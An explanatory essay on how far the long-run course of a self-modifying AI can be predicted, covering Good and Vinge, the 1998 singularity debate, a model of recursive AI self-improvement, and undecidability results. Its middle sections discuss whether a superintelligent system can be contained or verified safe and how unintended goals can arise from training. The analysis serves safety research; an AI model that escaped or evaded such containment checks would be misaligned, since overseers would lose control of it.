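# How far the long-run course of a self-modifying AI can be predicted

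## What there is to predict, and why it may be hard

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes the parts that produce its own behaviour, or designs the system that will replace it. Its trajectory is the sequence of abilities, goals and effects it goes through over time. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how much anyone can predict about such a trajectory. The disagreement has lasted partly because they often meant different things by "prediction".

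### What a system can change about itself

The mildest kind of self-modification is a change of memory. An assistant that handles a firm's letters might write a note that one client prefers replies in French, and load that note at the start of every later session. This changes its behaviour for good without changing the underlying model. A system can also add to its tools. An agent that keeps converting the same sort of spreadsheet can write a small program to do it and save the program for reuse. Or a system can change its workflow, the order of steps it follows, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions so that a second copy of the model checks each answer before it goes out.

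A self-modifying AI can change its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. For example, a model can write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, discard those that a checking program rejects, and train on the rest. This training changes its weights, which slightly changes everything it does. A system can also design a successor instead of changing itself, as when an AI system writes the training code for the next model and picks the data.

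A person can read a note or a script and delete it, but weights are harder to understand because nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose its layout, the data and a measure of error, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights (billions of them in a large model) by small steps in whatever direction lowers the error. Engineers can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell why the network gave one answer rather than another, or what it would do with an input unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have worked out what some internal parts of some networks do, but they are far from a full account, and if the system keeps modifying itself, their findings describe an older version.

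Systems other than opaque networks can also be hard to predict. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, did not know which move it would make on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. Deep Blue ran largely on rules that its engineers had written by hand. They understood the program, but foreseeing its moves would have meant carrying out the same enormous search.

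### Five things one might forecast

Predicting the course of a self-modifying AI can mean predicting several different things. Take a chess program that keeps retraining itself. We could try to predict a single action, such as its next move, a result, such as who wins the game, or its level of ability, such as its rating a year from now. We could also try to predict its goals, such as whether it will still play to win or will aim at something that merely went along with winning during training, like capturing pieces. Finally, we could try to predict the final state of affairs, which here means what becomes of competitive chess once the program and its successors have had their full effect.

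Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer another. For example, a beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain who will win but can hardly predict the moves.

*Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry by steven0461 in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too. The underlying idea, that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, is usually called Vinge's principle. This is an argument against exact and reliable prediction of particular choices. Yampolskiy defends a version of it, but grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it.

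Forecasts of results rest on a different kind of argument, which is that a competent agent will reach its goal by some route. This works only if the forecaster knows the goal and has good reason to believe the agent is competent. Ability is the only item on the list that researchers can measure repeatedly and plot against time, so forecasts of it rely on trends, and it is uncertain how long those will last. Researchers can't chart a system's goals this way, so they rely on theory about what a rational agent would do when it rewrites itself, and on experiments that test whether real systems behave like that. The final state of affairs depends on all the other items and on the world outside the system, and researchers can't test forecasts of it by experiment.

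### From Good's argument to Vinge's wall

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" and finds three main groups among them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In one of the early examples Sandberg cites, a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

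In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

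This argument gets much of its force from Good's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity. Machine design is one such activity, so the first step is true more or less by definition. The definition does not settle how much better each successor would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, there could be a long series of better machines without an explosion. Good thought it more probable than not that the explosion would happen within the twentieth century, but it did not.

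Good declined to forecast what the later machines would be like. Machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he must have thought something about its effects was foreseeable.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, went further at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that natural selection tries things out slowly, in the world, while people can run "what if" simulations much faster in their heads. This ability explains much of the difference between humans and other animals, and machines that ran such simulations faster still would make the future about as different from the human past. In the magazine version,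 *Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of such machines as a point where people must throw out their old models. He also cited as evidence that writers of hard science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

The writers' trouble is evidence that single actions are hard to predict. A novelist has to decide what particular characters do and in what order, and a writer who can't do that may still know quite a lot about how the story ends.

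### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that discussion of the singularity was too unfocused for anyone to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The discussion continued publicly on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

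The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims that people may mean by "the singularity": that machines will come to exceed human intelligence ("Superintelligence"), that technical progress will at some point become extremely fast ("Verticality"), and that beyond some point people can predict nothing ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but a person can accept the first two and reject the third.

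A simple growth model shows why Verticality does not imply Unpredictability, though the word "singularity" makes it easy to infer one from the other. Suppose that knowledge X grows according to X′ = gX^φ, an equation Sandberg takes from the economics of growth. When φ = 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite. When φ is greater than 1, so that knowledge brings increasing returns, X reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so something the equation leaves out must take over before then. Sandberg thinks such models can still describe growth well up to that point. Vinge, in his replies, also denied that anything becomes infinite, and said he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. But people may still know what happens at the point where a model fails. For example, the rule that water on a stove gets steadily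 hotter fails at boiling point, and anyone who has seen water boil can predict what happens next.

Bostrom's main complaint was that Unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that people could not know what the world will be like after superintelligence, not just that they don't know now. Nobody would then have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could foresee the results of present actions. The claim may still be true, however discouraging, but it is hard to live by. Vinge's own essay is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and advice on survival requires some idea of what is coming.

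He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably start a wave of colonisation that spreads into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly suggested that the laws of physics at least allow people to exclude some futures.

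According to the track hypothesis, Bostrom's most ambitious proposal, people will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have their values, and it will not change the most fundamental ones. Its technology will give it great power to make the world conform to those values. Each value it might plausibly hold therefore defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible, and the world will probably settle into one of a fairly small number of these. On this view, predicting the far future mainly means working out what the people who build the first superintelligence will want.

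Bostrom had already explored the idea in *Attractors and Values*, from February 1997, which gives the example of a world where two religions compete. That world has two attractors, dominion by one religion or by the other. A civilisation heading towards one attractor is unlikely to change course unless a major outside event intervenes. In a mailing-list post that July, *Re: After the Singularity*, Bostrom (1997) suggested that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that first builds a superintelligence could fix all later development in a growing sphere around the Earth.

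He acknowledged that such knowledge might be very limited. Someone who knew that the universe would end up with as much pleasure as possible might still be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would achieve this, or to imagine what living there would be like.

If the hypothesis is right, it greatly simplifies prediction by replacing a question about the remote future with one about values at a single moment. But every step has to hold. The assumption that the system keeps its fundamental values needs its own argument. There may also be several agents of comparable strength instead of a single dominant one, in which case no one set of values determines the outcome. The step about mistakes has probably aged worst. Bostrom treated unintended values as the product of a serious error, but engineers who train a neural network do not write its values in. They choose data and a measure of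 error and then have to find out what goals, if any, have resulted, so unintended goals can arise without an unusual blunder.

Hanson attacked a different part of Vinge's case, its reliance on the claim that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. He replied that this assumes no creature can understand anything about a more capable one. Goldfish fail to understand humans, he argued, because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, logic and developed sciences of the mind, and a creature that can reason abstractly at all should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind if someone explains it in enough detail. Groups also already understand and manage things that no individual member does. Hanson expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear as the possibilities multiply, with no point beyond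 which we can foresee nothing. He asked Vinge to stop using the word "unknowable" because it discouraged capable people from thinking further.

In the selection of mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney thought that even the animal comparison supported a moderate view, because insects do predict humans in the respects that matter to them. A butterfly instinctively avoids large animals, which works tolerably well against people with nets. Ants and lice thrive around humans without understanding human society. People might similarly predict a few simple things about posthumans. But insects got their rough model of large animals through natural selection over an enormous number of generations, and people meeting a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history.

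Vinge conceded a good deal and restated his position in what he called its mild form: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about abstract thought, only an intuition that still favoured the strong form. He also said that a more level-headed picture had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He sketched one such picture, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while a vast non-conscious organisation beneath it supplied extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand quite well what such a creature was trying to do but have no idea how it arrived at its solutions.

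Hanson was at first largely content with this, writing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, in a post that Finney and colleagues include, he complained that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to saying that big changes will follow when superhumans arrive. The complaint is fair, because "less understandable" fits almost any future until somebody specifies what people will understand less well, and by how much. Vinge's considerations bear mostly on actions and methods, whereas Bostrom's examples concern goals, results and end states, so it is quite possible that both are right.

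Vinge named some symptoms that would suggest whether a singularity was coming. If engineers kept building large systems with deterministic software engineering, he would bet that complexity would defeat them and no singularity would occur. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Trained neural networks fit that description fairly well. Another symptom would be that the most effective research organisations no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

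### AI's part in making AI

AI systems have begun to do some of the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI agents that write and debug code, propose experiments, analyse results, reproduce papers and sustain technical work for increasingly long periods. Human review and limited capacity for experiments can still slow this work as its volume grows.

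Even if an AI did a large share of the work, that alone would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Hanson explained why in 1998. Teachers teach the most valuable ideas first, so schooling has diminishing returns. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but progress in chips had not accelerated, because the design problems grew harder as the engineers improved.

Burtsev turns this contest between better researchers and harder problems into a model. The system in question is a whole research operation, people and computers included. Suppose that it makes a small extra gain ξ in research ability, over and above its expected course. Then

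dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

Here v is the current pace of progress, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as ability advances. The first term on the right therefore shrinks the gain. The second term feeds it: a is the boost that more capable AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and τ is the delay before it does. The outcome depends on the ratio

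R = χa/σ.

When R is above 1, a small gain produces larger gains in later development cycles. When R is below 1, its effect dies away.

The pace v multiplies both terms, so it drops out of the ratio. More money, computing power or staff can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying process may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a steep curve of test scores alone which regime the research is in.

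Because of the delay, an extra gain multiplies by at most R in each development cycle, even at a very high pace of research. For example, if R were 1.2 and a cycle took six months, the gain would take nearly two years to double. If a given approach to AI has a ceiling, σ rises without limit as ability nears it and R falls below 1 again, so the amplification stops until a new approach raises the ceiling.

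Laboratories also learn from one another, which can make two of them self-amplifying together even if neither is alone. Suppose each has a ratio of 0.7 for its own internal loop, which is too low for self-amplification, and receives a benefit from the other worth 0.4 on the same scale. In Burtsev's model the ratio for the pair is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is high enough. A company that measured only its own loop would miss the combined effect.

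All of these results are about a model, and Burtsev offers his numerical scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. Tom Cunningham and co-authors, whose work he cites, independently derived a closely related threshold from economic quantities, which is some reason to think the threshold does not depend on one particular set of equations. Where current research stands relative to the threshold is an empirical question. Existing evaluations test whether AI agents can engineer machine-learning systems, run experiments and replicate papers, but, as Burtsev points out, they do not yet measure how much improving those abilities raises the productivity of later AI development.

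## What mathematical proofs rule out, and what they leave open

Some limits on prediction are mathematically proven, so no later finding about AI research can remove them. But each proof applies only to a precisely defined kind of system and forecast, and writers on AI have sometimes repeated the conclusion without the definitions.

### A program that defies its own forecast

Suppose someone claims to have a forecasting program that reads the code of any other program and correctly predicts whether it will print 0 or 1. A sceptic can test the claim with a short program called Contrary, which does the following:

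1. Load Contrary's own code.
2. Run the forecasting program on that code.
3. If the forecast is 0, print 1. If the forecast is 1, print 0.

Whatever the forecast is, Contrary makes it false. A more advanced forecasting program would do no better, because the sceptic could copy it into Contrary instead. A forecasting program can avoid being wrong about Contrary only by giving no forecast. For example, a program that forecasts by running the code it reads would start Contrary, which would start the forecasting program on Contrary again, and so on without end, so no forecast would ever be given.

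The mathematician Alan Turing used this kind of construction in 1936 to study the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will ever finish. The contrary program loops forever if it is forecast to finish, and finishes at once if it is forecast to loop. Mathematicians call the problem undecidable because no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program and every input.

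The undecidability of the halting problem still leaves a lot of room for prediction. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains, any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, but it may answer correctly for others. (If it failed on only ten, a programmer could add the ten right answers and have a perfect algorithm, which cannot exist.) Undecidability also only affects questions without a deadline, such as whether a program will *ever* finish. Anyone can find out whether it will finish within a million steps by running it for a million steps, although the answer may then come no sooner than the event being predicted.

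Strictly, the theorem does not apply to a real computer either, because its memory is finite. Without new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so an observer could in principle find out which by waiting. But 300 bits of memory allow about 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so waiting is impractical.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. For example, no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Given any program P, a programmer can write a new one that first runs P in isolation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector of file deletion would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem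 covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. It does not cover features of the program's text, such as whether the code is longer than a hundred lines.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs that harm people. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running a program R on data D, which describes the state of the world, will harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run if and only if doing so will not harm humans. They then define a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out a harmful procedure. T can't hurt anybody, since it has no connection to the world. The combined program is therefore harmful exactly when T halts, so a working Harm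 function would solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent program would be able to simulate any other program, on input as complex as the world, and would have at least one harmful operation available to it. They conclude that containment is impossible in general and that people would at best have to accept a nonzero error rate. They also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

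In 2021, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. It argues that engineers need to prove things only about their own program, not about arbitrary programs, and can write that program so that it is easy to check. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

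Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They doubt that a machine restricted in this way could still help with epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that a system's ability to run any program does not mean it will run arbitrary ones. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

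CSER's logical point seems right. A system could even run arbitrary code safely inside a closed compartment, because one can prove that nothing gets out without determining what the code computes. The step from the theorem to containment also requires Control to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, a checker can block every program it fails to prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones. Such a checker is mathematically possible, but whether it would ever approve anything useful is an open question.

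Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, in an essay for an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, that the same reasoning would show calculators to be unpredictable, but they still put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an AI system is safe. Large language models can in principle carry out any computation, at least with external memory, and nobody has a reliable method for building a highly intelligent system without that power. A proof of safety also needs an exact specification of what counts as harm, which nobody has written.

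Self-modification makes the task harder, because a proof about today's version would also have to cover the versions that replace it. Requiring the system to prove each replacement part safe before adopting it runs into the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about a system's trust in its own proofs. The checker may also have to grow as the AI does. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with "busy beavers", programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before halting. Mathematicians may be able to identify the busy beaver of a given size, but as the size increases, the method they need becomes more complex without limit. Similarly, a checker of fixed size could become too simple to check an AI that kept enlarging its own code with no restrictions on what it wrote.

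Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of theorems and conjectures and recorded how firmly researchers had proved each one. They concluded that these deductive impossibility results rule out only 100 per cent guarantees. They also list the unpredictability of superhuman AI, for which Yampolskiy has offered a proof, but they mark the definition of "superhuman" as open to question.

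### Whether an agent can predict itself

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think another argument rules out any safety check that gives certainty, even for one particular, highly intelligent system. The first premise is that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty beforehand. The second is that if an algorithm could predict such a system's safety with certainty, the system could run it on itself and learn in advance how its deliberation would affect its chances of doing harm. It follows that no such algorithm exists.

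The second premise depends on the size of the algorithm. They argue that a safety check has to be simpler than the system it checks, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any method much simpler than itself. They acknowledge that someone might build an unintelligent check that is more complex than the agent, or an agent that can't run its own check, but they find neither promising. They also allow that an outsider with detailed knowledge of someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. The person would gain nothing from predicting their own choice this way, because working it out from the brain states would take longer than deciding.

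The argument resembles the case of Contrary, since an agent that can read a forecast of its own decision can decide otherwise. But the sceptic wrote Contrary to defy forecasts, and most agents have no such aim. A person who reads a forecast that she will order pasta may still order it. So self-reference alone is not enough to support the first premise. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the premise as intuitively plausible and admit they have no argument for it from first principles.

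The intuition that a decision can't be known before the agent deliberates is much stronger for an exact decision than for a broad class of decisions. A chess program that discards illegal moves before comparing the rest has to search to choose a move, but anyone who reads the code can be certain that the move will be legal. Similarly, a safety check only needs to establish that the agent's decision will fall within certain bounds. This is easier in chess because legality has an exact definition, but that difference is about how hard the bounds are to specify and has little to do with the nature of deliberation.

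Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. People can be fairly confident, without thinking it through, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. To cast doubt on such forecasts for AI, they cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI, and might need checking just as much. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorem more narrowly, as a result about the simplest of the optimal regulators, and point out that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at a tolerable temperature without a model of the room's contents.

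### What nobody has learned yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The second claim is nearly a matter of logic, because a forecaster who predicted exactly what someone will discover next year would have to state the discovery now, and it would then be this year's discovery. Popper thought this limit applied to calculating machines as much as to scientists.

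If a self-modifying system learns from the world, its behaviour next year depends on the code it will have by then, which depends on inputs it hasn't yet received. To forecast that behaviour exactly, one would need to know those inputs, what the system will learn from them, how its actions will change later inputs, and how its new code will respond to them. Someone who knew all this in advance would have little reason to have the system learn.

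This is a strong argument against predicting the content of discoveries, but it does not rule out predicting their rate, because estimating how many there will be doesn't require knowing what they are. Astronomers can estimate how many new asteroids they will find next year from the power of their telescopes, the area of sky they plan to cover and the counts from earlier years, without knowing where those asteroids are. Similarly, engineers may be able to predict roughly how far a neural network's error will fall during training, even though they can't write down its final weights in advance. Popper himself allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

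Such forecasts are weak because they assume the search will continue in much the same way. If someone invents a far better telescope, the old counts become a poor guide, and Popper's argument implies that nobody could have described the invention in detail beforehand. Most newly found asteroids don't help astronomers find more, but a self-modifying AI can discover better ways of making discoveries, so uncertainty about what it will discover also makes its rate of discovery uncertain. The rate is harder to predict if progress comes from a few large improvements than if it comes from many small ones, which tend to average out.

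Mathematics can't prove the missing assumption of regularity. The "no free lunch" theorems, included in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, imply that if all possible learning problems were equally likely, every method of learning from past data would do equally well on average. Extending a trend can beat guessing only because the actual world is more regular than that.

People can also know some things about content in advance. A proof can cover all possible inputs. If engineers prove that a program never opens a network connection, this holds whatever the program later reads, provided it can't replace the code the proof is about. People can also rule out discoveries that would contradict a theorem. No successor of an AI, however intelligent, will find an algorithm that solves the halting problem for every program.

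### Systems that keep producing something new

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer, with no known stopping point. Biological evolution is the usual example, and a self-modifying AI might become another. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers require only continual novelty, while others require complexity that can grow without limit.

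*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) defines open-ended evolution in terms of growing complexity and proves that a system whose complexity grows stably must be undecidable. The proof covers deterministic systems whose starting state and rule are known and together fix every later state. Requiring only that such a system always has a more complex state ahead of it is too weak a test of open-endedness, because a program that merely counts upward reaches numbers that take longer and longer to describe.

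They therefore define *strong* open-endedness, which also requires that complexity never fall back very far. If C measures complexity and n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on are successive states, then for every i ≤ j

C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j),

where the permitted drop γ must grow more slowly than the complexity itself.

Kolmogorov complexity, the best-known choice for C, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It is highest for random strings, so by this measure a long record of coin tosses is more complex than a novel of the same length. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues instead use three measures that give low values to random strings: sophistication, coarse sophistication and busy beaver logical depth. For instance, a string can be described by a program that captures its structure plus leftover data that have none, and sophistication is the length of the program alone.

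In the theorem, a system is adapted to its environment when a short program can recover a description of the environment from the system's state. Because the environment may change, the system may become adapted at a series of times. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if the adapted states show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can compute this series or identify more than a finite number of the times in it.

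To see why, suppose an algorithm could calculate the time of the i-th adapted state. Anyone could then reconstruct that state from the system's rules, its starting point, the algorithm and the number i. Only i changes from one adapted state to the next, so the rest can supply only a fixed amount of structure. When i has no pattern, it adds data but hardly any structure. The sophistication of the adapted states would therefore keep returning to low values, never much above a bound that grows extremely slowly, like log log i. Strong open-endedness does not allow sophistication to keep falling back in this way.

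The result is that no algorithm can identify in advance all the moments at which an open-ended system will fit its environment. This is much narrower than saying that such systems are unpredictable, because anyone can find the state of one at step one million by running it for a million steps.

The theorem also assumes an infinite number of possible states, which no machine with fixed memory has. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that an algorithm by Charles Bennett, who introduced logical depth, is a challenge to this. Their example of a strongly open-ended system is not computable, because running it would require solving the halting problem. They have therefore shown what a computable system of this kind would have to be like, but have not given an example of one. It would also be hard to show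 that an actual AI was such a system, because the three measures are based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute.

Finite systems can keep producing novelty for a long time without meeting these conditions. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 on-off nodes for a million steps each and measured how much they kept moving between different long-lasting patterns. Deterministic networks settled into a single cycle and scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally switched at random between sets of rules scored higher when their wiring was sparse and regular and all nodes updated together, but networks with the same switching, uneven wiring and irregular updating also scored close to zero. For a real AI system, the specific way it changes may therefore matter more than whether it meets the conditions of a theorem about infinite time.

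### Processes without a shortcut

Even if an algorithm can answer a question about a system's future, it may not be able to do so ahead of time. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its exact later state is to run every step or do an equal amount of work. If a self-modifying AI's development were irreducible, there would be no faster way to find out exactly what it would become than to let it develop. Nobody has proved that any actual AI system develops this way, but it is a reasonable worry.

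Irreducibility is different from chaos, in which small errors of measurement grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays within a tolerance δ:

T = (1/λ) log(δ/Cε).

Here ε is the initial error, λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the first measurement adds only the same fixed amount of time to the forecast. Ganguly also argues that an agent can't in general compute its own prediction horizon, but offers only a sketch of a proof. With an irreducible process, by contrast, even a forecaster who knows the starting state and the rule perfectly has no faster method than running it.

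In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out that people rarely need to know a system's exact state. For example, physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether irreducible processes might also have coarse-grained descriptions that are easy to predict, and looked for them in cellular automata.

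An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some quickly settle down, while others produce rows that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so some questions about its future are undecidable.

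To coarse-grain a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with a single cell. They then look for a simpler rule that the shortened row obeys. Running the original automaton for N steps and then shortening the row must give exactly the same result as shortening it first and running the new rule for one step, for every starting row.

They describe the case of rule 146 in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Under this rule a cell becomes black if it and its neighbours form the pattern 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes white. Over time it produces rows that look random. Now divide the row into triplets and replace each by a black cell if all three of its cells are black, and by a white cell otherwise. The shortened row obeys rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both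 its neighbours are black. For example, take a block of nine black cells with only white cells around it:

| Step | Rule 146, in triplets | Shortened row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

A forecaster can go from the top of the right-hand column to the bottom in one step of rule 128, without working out the rows between. Long forecasts need only arithmetic, because a run of black cells under rule 128 loses one cell at each end per step. A run of 1,001 black triplets with other triplets on either side will therefore be gone after 501 steps of rule 128, or 1,503 steps of rule 146, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

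The drawback is that seven of the eight possible triplets now look the same. In the last row of the table, 101 and 010 both become 0, so the description loses the alternating pattern that has spread outwards. If someone swaps one non-black triplet for another in the starting row, the effects can spread through rule 146 without limit, while the shortened row stays exactly the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such detail relevant because it affects the long-run behaviour. Discarding only irrelevant detail, which has no such effect, preserves all the long-run behaviour but simplifies much less. With blocks of six cells, they reduced the 64 possible blocks of rule 146 only to 62.

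Researchers have coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. The researchers do not know whether a larger search would succeed with these rules or whether the obstacle is more fundamental.

The figure of 240 makes irreducible systems look more tractable than the evidence supports. Rule 146 looks complicated, but nobody has proved it irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule with such a proof when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only where that block occurs, the whole coarse row is white after one step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld got a better result with a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can emulate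 all other cellular automata. Its four-colour coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure, although they had some freedom in completing the automaton's rule and chose a convenient completion.

So an irreducible process can have predictable features. Based on numerical experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse description if its cells are grouped into large enough blocks. They suspect this is because a short rule contains too little information to produce complicated behaviour at every scale. It's unclear how far this carries over to a learning AI, which keeps taking in new information from outside.

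A forecaster also can't pick any quantity of interest and expect it to follow a simple rule, because the system determines which simplified descriptions work. In some evolving systems, an average does change in a regular way, as the average fitness of bacteria does in long experiments. But even if an AI's average error followed a smooth curve, the way it treats people might not change so regularly.

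### Which forecasts the proofs affect

Almost all of these arguments imply that single actions are the hardest to predict. An agent that can read a forecast of its next move may defy it, its actions may depend on things it hasn't yet learned, and there may be no way to compute its move sooner than the agent does. The arguments limit predictions of results less. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program will reach a particular result.

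Popper's argument allows forecasts of a system's ability, unless the system discovers a much better way to improve itself. The open-endedness theorem also concerns ability, but it covers only the question of when a system with unlimited memory will be adapted to its surroundings.

If a program's goals depend only on what it does, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can identify the goals of every program. Researchers can still collect evidence about the goals of a particular system. The self-prediction argument, even if sound, would rule out only certainty about whether the system's decisions will stay within given bounds.

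Undecidability most directly affects forecasts of the final state, because these have no time limit. Yet the final state is sometimes the easiest thing to predict. Under rule 146, a finite block of black triplets will certainly disappear, even though the cells around it may change in ways that nobody can summarise.

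## Predicting a smarter agent from its goals

Mathematical proofs place much stricter limits on predicting an agent's individual actions than on predicting their results. The theory of rational agency supports the same distinction for a different reason. People who know what a more intelligent agent wants and how capable it is can sometimes predict where its actions will lead, even when they can't work out what it will do next.

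### Vinge's principle and a proof of it

Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than our own, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a reference site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material about AI, quotes Vinge's account in *Vingean uncertainty*. A companion entry, *Vinge's Principle*, limits the principle to domains where perfect play is out of reach and illustrates it with Deep Blue. Anyone who knew Deep Blue's move in every position could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

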